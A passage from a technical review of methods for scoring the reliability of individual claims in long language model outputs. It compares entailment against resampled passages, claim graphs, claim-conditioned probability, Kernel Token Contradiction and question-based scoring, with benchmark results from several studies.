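| An invented award that appears nowhere else | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

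Entailment wrongly ranks the true but rarely mentioned claim below the guess. Non-contradiction ranks those two correctly but gives the invented award a perfect score, because a passage about something else can't contradict it.

The same problem arises with the two invented models from earlier if we resample only one sentence. Model A mentions Lindqvist's profession only a quarter of the time, but always says botanist when it does. Model B always mentions her profession and chooses botanist a quarter of the time. The claim that she was a botanist has an entailment score of 0.25 for both models, so entailment doesn't distinguish knowledge from guessing. The non-contradiction score is 1.0 for model A and 0.25 for model B. Resampling whole passages reduces the problem with entailment, because a full biography usually covers the main subjects.

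### Why counting silence as doubt can work

When Bouchard and colleagues scored individual claims, entailment nevertheless had a higher AUROC than the other two formulas in all ten combinations of five models and two datasets. One dataset covered biographies, and the other covered topics in science and geography.

A likely reason is that real fabrications often resemble the invented award. A model that has learned a person's main achievements tends to repeat them across samples, but it could invent many different awards, so the same one is unlikely to recur. A claim's omission from other samples is then evidence against it, even though omission is also a form of structural variation.

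The grading may also favour entailment. A language model marked each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. A true but obscure fact is less likely to appear in either that article or the other samples, so the grader may mark it as unsupported. A score that counts a claim's absence from other samples against it would then look more accurate than it is. To limit such grading mistakes, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, left people and things with very short Wikipedia pages out of one of their datasets.

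Entailment's advantage was less consistent for whole responses. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each response and correlated the averages with the share of claims that were correct. On biographies, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 for entailment and 0.36 to 0.56 for non-contradiction. But on science and geography topics, non-contradiction was among the best ways to combine claim scores. This may be because the model can generate many true claims about a chemical element or a mountain, so its samples overlap less even when they are accurate.

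The best way to treat a sample that doesn't mention a claim depends on how the model selects its facts. The omission suggests that the claim may be false if the model nearly always includes what it knows, but it is little evidence either way if the model picks from a large store of facts.

### Claim graphs

Entailment scoring normally treats each claim separately. Jiang and colleagues also use information about which claims appear together. Their method has four steps:

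1. Sample five or ten responses to the same prompt, one of them at a temperature of zero.
2. Split five of the responses into atomic claims and merge the lists, dropping any claim that an earlier one already entails.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each response and each claim, and connect a response to a claim if the response entails it.
4. Score each claim by how central its point is in the graph.

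The simplest measure of a claim's centrality is its number of connections. Dividing this by the number of responses gives the share of responses that entail the claim, so the measure adds nothing to entailment scoring. The graph doesn't distinguish a response that contradicts the claim from one that never mentions it, because neither is connected to the claim.

Closeness centrality uses more of the graph. It is the reciprocal of a claim's average distance from the other points, where distance is the smallest number of connections between them. Suppose four responses contain these claims:

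| Response | Claims it entails |
|---|---|
| 1 | Botanist, born in 1871, lived in Leipzig, had two sisters |
| 2 | Botanist, born in 1871, lived in Leipzig |
| 3 | Botanist, born in 1871, lived in Leipzig |
| 4 | Botanist, won a royal medal |

Only one response supports the claim about the sisters, and only one supports the claim about the medal, so both have an entailment score of 0.25. But the average distance to the other eight points is 2.5 for the sisters claim and 3.0 for the medal claim, which gives closeness centrality scores of 0.40 and 0.33. The sisters claim scores higher because it appears beside claims that other responses support.

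This can partly make up for responses that omit a fact, because a seldom-mentioned fact scores higher when it appears alongside reliable claims. But a false detail in an otherwise accurate biography gets the same increase. If response 1 had invented the sisters, the claim about them would still score 0.40.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on biographies and on a second set of topics. Closeness centrality had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and number of samples, exceeding the plain share of supporting responses by 0.016 to 0.057. False claims tended to be farther from other claims in the graph than true ones were, a pattern the measure relies on.

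Some of this lead probably comes from breaking ties. With five responses, a claim from one of them can have only five levels of support, so many claims tie. On biographies by GPT-3.5, adding the model's stated confidence to the share of supporting responses raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.870, and closeness centrality reached 0.892. The graph therefore seems to do more than break ties, but it perhaps adds less than the comparison with plain entailment suggests.

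### Scoring the words the model didn't choose

Token-level methods avoid resampling by using the alternatives at each step of one response. Liang and colleagues say that methods based on meaning require resampling, but claim-conditioned probability, a score from Fadeeva and colleagues, partly avoids it. The score groups the likely alternatives to each word by meaning, so one response provides several possible values for the same fact.

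The aim is to find the probability of the meaning the model chose, given the text so far and the type of claim it is making. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(meaning given type) = P(meaning and type) / P(type)

where every probability also depends on the text so far. If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, the numerator is simply P(meaning). To get it, add up the probabilities of all the words that express that meaning. To get the denominator, add up the probabilities of all the words that would make the same type of claim.

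An entailment model decides which words belong in each sum. The method takes the ten most likely words at a given position, substitutes each one for the word the model wrote, and compares the new text with the original:

- If the new text entails the original, the two words have the same meaning.
- If it contradicts the original, the new word is a rival value for the same fact.
- If it is neutral, the new word would begin another type of claim, and the method ignores it.

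The claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is therefore

CCP = Σ p(entailing words) / [Σ p(entailing words) + Σ p(contradicting words)]

Suppose a model writes "Lindqvist graduated in painting", and these were its options after "in":

| Word | Probability | Label | In the numerator? | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.40 | Entails | Yes | Yes |
| art | 0.10 | Entails | Yes | Yes |
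| acting | 0.20 | Contradicts | No | Yes |
| sculpture | 0.10 | Contradicts | No | Yes |
| 1893 | 0.20 | Neutral | No | No |

The score is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The raw probability of "painting" is 0.40. Adding the probability of "art" removes the effect of wording and raises the figure to 0.50, and dropping the year removes the effect of structure and raises it to 0.625. These steps undo the multiplication in the chain rule from earlier. The model makes this type of claim with probability 0.80, gives it this value with probability 0.625, and uses this word for that value with probability 0.80, which multiply to 0.40.

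The score depends heavily on the entailment model's labels. Strictly, a degree in art doesn't entail a degree in painting. The score would be 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57 if the model labeled "art" neutral, and 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 if it labeled "art" a contradiction.

The method calculates a claim's uncertainty by multiplying the scores of its words and subtracting the product from 1. If the claim also included "Leipzig", with a CCP of 0.9, its uncertainty would be 1 − 0.625 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44. Function words such as "a" and "in" count as certain, so they don't affect the product.

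### What claim-conditioned probability can miss

CCP measures factual uncertainty only at the words that state the fact, but earlier words may already have ruled out some answers. Model B gives equal probability to Lindqvist being a botanist, chemist, translator or engineer. Writing "She worked as a" rules out "engineer", which needs "an". Three professions remain, so "botanist" has a CCP of 1/3 instead of 1/4. CCP leaves out the uncertainty in choosing between "a" and "an" because it treats both words as certain.

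CCP also misses uncertainty about a claim that the earlier text already implies, as do questions asked with that text in view. Once model B has generated a guess that Lindqvist was a botanist, "botany" as her subject has a CCP of 1.

### How well it worked in 2024

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people and used FActScore to check the claims. The models they tested are now old, and even the best results were modest.

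| Model | AUROC of CCP | Best other score tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The other scores were the probability of the words, two related measures and P(True). None of them used resampled passages, so these results can't show how CCP compares with entailment scoring.

On 100 claims by Vicuna that people had checked, CCP scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore itself, which can consult Wikipedia. But only about 30 were false, so the difference could easily be due to chance. CCP also led in tests on Chinese, Arabic and Russian biographies, but its lead was only 0.01 for the Chinese model, and CCP scored just 0.56 for GPT-4 in Arabic.

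It is less clear how much of the benefit came from sorting words by meaning. For Vicuna, CCP's AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for raw word probabilities. Scoring function words like any other words lowered CCP's AUROC to 0.63, so ignoring them accounted for about half of its lead.

The amount of context given to the entailment model mattered much more than the model's size. AUROC was 0.66 when the model was given the claim's words up to the one in question, but 0.59 when it was given the whole sentence up to that point. With the longer context, the two versions in each pair shared so much text that the model labelled too many pairs as entailment. A model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

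### Replacing the entailment model with word statistics

Running an entailment model at every word takes time, and most such models were trained on English text. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entailment model with counts from Wikipedia. For each token, the method records the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. Two tokens with similar neighbours can usually replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as rival values. For example, "699" and "499" can both follow "$1,", but they would give different prices.

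Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) treats two tokens with different neighbours as non-contradicting, whether they are unrelated or different ways of saying the same thing. It is therefore meant to discount both structural and wording variation with a single measure, while CCP handles them separately.

KTC takes the 24 most likely tokens at each position and connects the ones that don't contradict each other, with stronger connections between less similar tokens. It then combines these connections with the token probabilities in a matrix and computes the matrix's von Neumann entropy, which applies the usual entropy formula to its eigenvalues. If all the tokens contradict each other, the result is the ordinary entropy of their probabilities. If none do, the result is close to zero, however evenly the probability is spread.

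The word statistics are only a rough guide to contradiction. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, 100 pairs of synonyms averaged 0.86, and 100 pairs of related but different things, such as France and Germany, averaged 0.57. Pairs of months scored a suitably low 0.24. But pairs of animals scored 0.83, almost the same as synonyms, so the method could treat uncertainty about which animal someone studied as a choice of wording.

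The matrix can also hide a contradiction. Suppose two rival tokens have a probability of almost 0.5 each, and the other 22 are unrelated to them and to one another. The matrix doesn't connect the rivals directly, but it connects each of them to all the others, and these indirect links largely merge them. With one of the recommended settings, the score is about 0.08, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. Real tokens rarely form such an extreme pattern, but the example shows that unlikely, unrelated tokens can lower the score even when the model's probability is split almost evenly between two contradictory values.

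Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 698 human-labeled responses in English, French, German and Spanish from 16 models. They also used 4,673 automatically labeled responses to check whether their chosen settings worked on new data. The table gives the best result for each method. High-precision scores cover only the claims a method rates most suspicious, up to the point where it has found a fifth of the false ones.

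| Method | AUROC, human labels | High-precision score, human labels | AUROC, automatic labels | High-precision score, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTC | 0.680 | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.935 |
| CCP | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.937 |
| Token entropy | 0.673 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.888 |

KTC clearly performed best on the most suspicious claims in the responses with human labels, but the researchers had chosen its best settings using those same responses. On the responses with automatic labels, its lead over CCP disappeared, though they note that errors in those labels could have hidden a real difference. Over the full range of claims, KTC was slightly worse than CCP and only 0.007 to 0.015 better than plain token entropy, which does not account for meaning.

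Speed is a stronger argument for KTC. It added 5.6% to text generation time using only an ordinary processor, while CCP versions with similar AUROC added at least 46% even with a graphics processor. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 3% to 8% for CCP, so its overhead seems to depend heavily on hardware and settings, which differed between the two tests.

### Many samples or access to probabilities

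Entailment scoring works with any model that users can prompt repeatedly. With ten samples, it needs 11 extra calls, ten to generate the samples and one to split the response into claims. Bouchard and colleagues had about 25 claims per response, so they needed about 250 entailment comparisons. A claim graph needs about 31 extra calls and 750 comparisons, because it also has to split and merge the claims from the samples.

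The compute these methods need grows more slowly with the number of claims than the compute needed for asking questions, because every claim uses the same set of passages. Bouchard and colleagues asked one question per claim and sampled six answers to each, which takes about 176 extra calls for 25 claims, although each answer is much shorter than a passage. They also found almost no further improvement beyond five sampled passages, so entailment scoring can use about half as much compute as it would with ten.

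CCP and KTC need no extra passages, but they need the probabilities of several alternatives at each step. The GPT-3.5 service provided only five, and Fadeeva and colleagues suggest this may explain CCP's weaker results with that model. In their tests on Vicuna, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

Another model's probabilities are a poor substitute for those of the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA to score passages written by GPT-3, the best correlation with human judgements was 0.36, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Models phrase things differently, so LLaMA may assign a sentence a low probability just because of its wording.

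## What the comparisons found

Three studies have compared question-based scoring with other ways of finding false claims in long texts. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they compared the questions with different methods. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, found that writing questions about each claim improved detection. Bouchard and colleagues found that questions did much worse than checking claims against resampled passages. Fan and colleagues also got weak results from questions alone, but they got their best score by combining questions with resampled passages.

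### Questions compared with the original prompt

Bakman and colleagues wanted to know whether scores designed for short answers, such as semantic entropy and P(True), could rate single claims in a long text. These scores need a question and an answer, and the researchers tried three ways of supplying them:

- Naive application uses the original prompt as the question and the claim as the answer.
- Question generation writes a question that the claim would answer, and again uses the claim as the answer.
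- Question and answer generation writes the same kind of question but has the model answer it again. If the new answer means the same as the claim, the method scores that answer. If it doesn't, the claim gets a very high uncertainty.

The comparisons tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact prompts, which produced 5,883 claims. GPT-4o-mini labelled each claim as supported or unsupported using Google search results. The measure was the prediction rejection ratio, on which a perfect ranking scores 1.

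Question and answer generation did best overall, and naive application did worst. Asking five questions per claim and averaging the scores was better than asking one, with few exceptions. All the methods were less accurate than the same kinds of score on short trivia questions. The article shows the long-text results only as bar charts, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

Naive application of semantic entropy is a weak baseline because it gives every claim in a text the same score. The score depends only on the question and the sampled answers, so it stays the same whichever answer we rate. If the question is "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue", the score might pick out a doubtful biography, but it can't separate a false claim from a true one within it. Almost any method that treats claims individually should do better.

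For semantic entropy, the two methods that write questions also differ only in whether the new answer has to match the claim. If question and answer generation leads here too, as it does in general, its lead comes from that check.

### Questions compared with resampled passages

Bouchard and colleagues compared the question-based scores with stronger alternatives. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on 900 prompts, 500 for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. Each model wrote one response to check and ten more for comparison. For the question-based scores, the model answered one question per claim, or two per sentence, and answered each question six times.

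The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each type, averaged over the five models.

| Type of score | Claims, biographies | Claims, science and geography | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with resampled passages | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claim graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agreement among answers to questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
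| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For individual models, questions about atomic claims scored between 0.56 and 0.65, and claim-response entailment scored between 0.67 and 0.79. Picking the best score of each type can't explain this gap, because the best was chosen from five scores for the questions and only three for entailment. Asking the model to state its confidence in a claim, which takes a single call, did better than the questions in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

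The stronger scores are useful for editing. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. But those figures imply that about 54% of the removed claims were correct, so the filtering also removed a lot of true information. Filtering by question-based scores helped less.

Fan and colleagues used six models, GPT-4o and five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. These are their average AUROCs:

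| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of the answers to questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Share of passages that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality in a claim graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Support from passages combined with questioning | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The combined score beat support from passages alone for every model on both datasets, by 0.008 to 0.047. Asking questions without showing the model the passage therefore seems to add something that more passages don't. Some of the gain may have another source, though, because the model itself judges how far its answers contradict the passage, and it could use knowledge that isn't in the answers. The published formula also doesn't make clear how the two parts of the score combine.

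These results also help compare claim-conditioned probability with resampling, a comparison missing from the paper that introduced the method. On biographies by the five open models, claim-conditioned probability averaged 0.65, compared with 0.85 for support from passages.

GPT-4o is the only model both studies tested, and their results for it agree closely. On biographies, the question-based score reached 0.618 in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues and 0.617 in those by Fan and colleagues. Entailment reached 0.724 and 0.732, respectively. The studies also used a similar number of answers per claim, six in one and an average of 6.6 in the other. But results for the open models varied widely. For Qwen2, the entropy of the answers reached 0.838, so question-based scoring isn't weak for every model.

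### How questions can win one comparison and lose another

Using questions could easily work better than naive application but worse than claim-response entailment. This can be checked within one study, because Bouchard and colleagues correlated both ordinary semantic entropy over resampled passages and the averaged claim scores with the accuracy of whole responses. The table gives the average correlation over the five models, with all scores oriented so that higher means more confident.

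| Score for the whole response | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over whole passages | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy over answers to questions | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Absence of contradictions among answers to questions | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Claim-response non-contradiction | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.67 | 0.27 |

On biographies, the question-based approach fell between the other two. Semantic entropy over whole passages had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.47, depending on the model.

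Semantic entropy also did better with questions than with whole passages in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The original biography experiments by Farquhar and colleagues did not establish how much questions improve on resampling, and this result is the closest any of the three studies comes to measuring it. The comparison somewhat favors the questions, because they produced about 150 short answers per response, while the whole-passage score used only about ten passages. It also didn't include resampling single sentences.

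Comparing whole passages can work better with a different measure. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, had an average correlation of 0.59 on biographies without splitting them into claims. Unlike two-way entailment, it counts partial agreement, so the all-or-nothing grouping seems to be a large part of the problem on biographies. On science and geography, however, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.02.

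On science and geography, counting contradictions among the answers to questions gave the highest correlation, or one within 0.01 of it, for all five models. This is surprising because the same kind of score ranked individual claims poorly. Averaging may explain the difference, though the study didn't test this. A badly aimed question distorts the score of only one claim, and over nearly 30 claims many of these distortions should cancel out. But when the resampled passages cover different facts, the entailment scores of many claims fall together, so averaging doesn't help.

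### Claim size, number of questions and the check against the claim

Questions did better than the alternative in one study and worse in another because the two studies compared them with different methods. Three other differences between the studies might explain how much worse they did.

Atomic claims often make poor questions, so larger units might help. At sentence level, the gap between passages and questions on biographies shrank from 0.133 to 0.017, but only 0.035 of that came from questions doing better, and the other 0.081 came from the comparison with passages doing worse. A sentence can mix true and false claims, and the graders accepted only 44% of sentences on average, compared with 72% of claims. The near tie between sentence scores is therefore weak evidence for questions.

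Claim size can't explain the good result for questions in the earlier study either. Bakman and colleagues split their texts into small claims, then broke up any that still contained several facts. One biography produced "Andrew Shue is an American actor", "Andrew Shue is a producer" and a third claim about playing soccer. These claims raise the same difficulty as Katherine Ryan's professions.

Asking more questions seems to help, since five did better than one. But the numbers tried so far haven't been enough to match entailment. Fan and colleagues asked about 2.2 questions per claim, and using the answers still worked much worse than using the passages. The quality of the questions may matter as much as the number. One example that Bakman and colleagues gave the model to imitate, "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?", contains the claim. Another asks for Abraham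 Lincoln's most significant contribution, which has several defensible answers.

The most important of the three differences may be how the studies compared answers. Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with each other, so a false claim can get a perfect score if the model repeatedly gives the same answer, even if that answer differs from the claim. Farquhar and colleagues included the claim among the answers, and Bakman and colleagues penalised the claim if the new answer didn't match it.

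With five questions, this penalty probably dominates the average. If it is more than four times the largest ordinary score, a claim that fails to match two of its new answers always ranks below a claim that fails to match one. The method then ranks claims mostly by their number of matches and uses semantic entropy only to break ties.

A simple test would be to score each claim by the share of new answers that agree with it. Running this test on the data from Bouchard and colleagues would take about 150 extra comparisons per response, but no further questions or answers. None of the three studies reports this score on its own, so we can't tell how much of the gap it would close.

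### Whether leaving a fact out is a sign of doubt

Entailment ranked claims better than non-contradiction or the ratio used in LUQ for all ten combinations of model and dataset. A claim's entailment score falls when a passage doesn't mention the claim. On biographies, the average AUROCs were 0.77 for entailment, 0.69 for non-contradiction and 0.74 for the ratio. On science and geography, they were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.67, respectively.

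This suggests that omission is itself a sign of doubt, but Bouchard and colleagues did not include a score that would test this directly. Such a score would rank claims by how often their subject appears in the passages, regardless of what is said about it.

Part of entailment's lead over non-contradiction could still come from grading that penalises obscure true facts, because the grader was told to reject any claim the Wikipedia article didn't support, even if the article didn't contradict it. GPT-4o agreed with the original grader on 89% to 92% of a sample of claims, but this doesn't rule out the problem if both models followed the same rule. The science and geography topics had the longest articles in their categories, which should reduce such mistakes. The lead was smaller on those topics but remained, at 0.05 compared with 0.08.

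On science and geography, entailment ranked claims better than non-contradiction but ranked whole responses worse, with an average correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.43 for non-contradiction. The samples contained about 2.6 times as many distinct claims as a single response on these topics and 2.9 times as many on biographies, so less overlap between samples doesn't seem to be the reason.

One guess that fits both results is that the kind of content that varied between responses may matter more than the amount. Many of the claims that appear only once could be inventions when the subject is an obscure person, whereas more of them could be true when the subject is a well-documented mountain and the model simply happened to select different facts. Omission would then be useful for comparing claims about the same subject but misleading for comparing responses about different subjects.

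Luo and colleagues found more evidence that silence can mean different things. When "neutral" is a sentence's most likely label on average, their method compares the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If these differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into atomic facts and scores those. Otherwise it skips the sentence as irrelevant. Removing this step made the scores track factuality less well on both biographies and LongFact, as did giving every skipped sentence an uncertainty of 0.5 or adding the neutral probability to the score with a fixed weight. The researchers evaluated whole responses, so their results don't show whether a particular omitted claim is likely to be false.

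Counting silence as a third kind of answer can make an invented claim look more certain than a true one. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 new responses to the same prompt, sorted the responses by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or were neutral, and used the entropy over these three groups as the score. If one response entails an invented award and the other 24 don't mention it, the entropy is only 0.17, so the award looks almost certain. A true fact that appears in 13 of the 25 responses and is missing from the rest gets 0.69.

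This may also explain the low entropy that Chakrabarti found on fabrications that followed other fabrications. The new responses started from the prompt, so they did not share the earlier false claims. The later fabrications may have been so specific that few other responses mentioned them. Their average entropy in the largest model was 0.167, close to the figure for the invented award, although different mixtures of values can give the same average. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that earlier text hides uncertainty.

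### What the methods cost

For a response with 25 claims, question-based scoring as Bouchard and colleagues ran it needs 176 extra generations. Claim-response entailment needs 11 with ten samples, or six with five samples. The original question-based procedure from Farquhar and colleagues, with six questions per claim and three answers to each question, would need 501.

Counting generations exaggerates the difference in compute, because the answers are short. A biography in these tests averaged about 90 words, so ten samples come to about 900 words, while 150 answers would come to 750 if each had five words. The rest of the compute goes to reading the input text for each call.

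Comparing texts can take more computation than writing them. The small entailment model that Bouchard and colleagues used took roughly 20 seconds per response on one modest graphics processor. Fan and colleagues instead prompted a large language model. For an average topic, it used 135,597 tokens to judge whether the passages supported the claims from all five responses. Writing and answering the questions took about 40,000 tokens, and checking the answers for contradictions took another 73,609.

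With a large model as the judge, asking the questions takes less compute than the judging. Fan and colleagues report that their combined method uses about 47% more tokens than a claim graph, but that comparison includes grading claims against Wikipedia, which someone using the method wouldn't need to do. Without the grading, the increase is about 81%, for an average gain in AUROC of 0.02 to 0.03.

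Claim-response entailment with five samples and a small entailment model is the sensible default for most uses. Questions are more useful as a second check on claims that several passages support, because resampling alone would accept those claims.

### Results for newer models

All these scores are for models that newer ones have since overtaken. Later studies haven't tested the newer models either. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) includes long-form tests but still reports results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and two older open models, and the largest model Chakrabarti tested had 8 billion parameters.

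Wang and Zhang tested more recent models, but only on question answering. None of the 24 methods was best in every condition, but methods that combined several signals did well in most. Bakman and colleagues also found that combining scores helped on short answers. On trivia questions, the best single score for GPT-4o-mini had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.77, and a simple average of all the scores, rescaled to a common range, reached 0.83. These results make it more plausible that adding questions to passages would still help with newer models, even if the size of the gain changes.

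Some results suggest that errors become harder to find as models improve. In the biographies tested by Bouchard and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate model, with 79% of its claims correct, and claim-response entailment had its lowest AUROC on those claims. GPT-4o also had the lowest score for support from passages among the six models tested by Fan and colleagues. This would fit the earlier finding that the errors larger models still make are more often ones they repeat. But science and geography showed no such pattern, and the comparison covers only a few models.

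The scores worked about as well on the two Gemini models, which reason before answering by default, as on the other models. Bouchard and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned or test models built mainly for reasoning, so the effect of longer reasoning on these scores is unknown.
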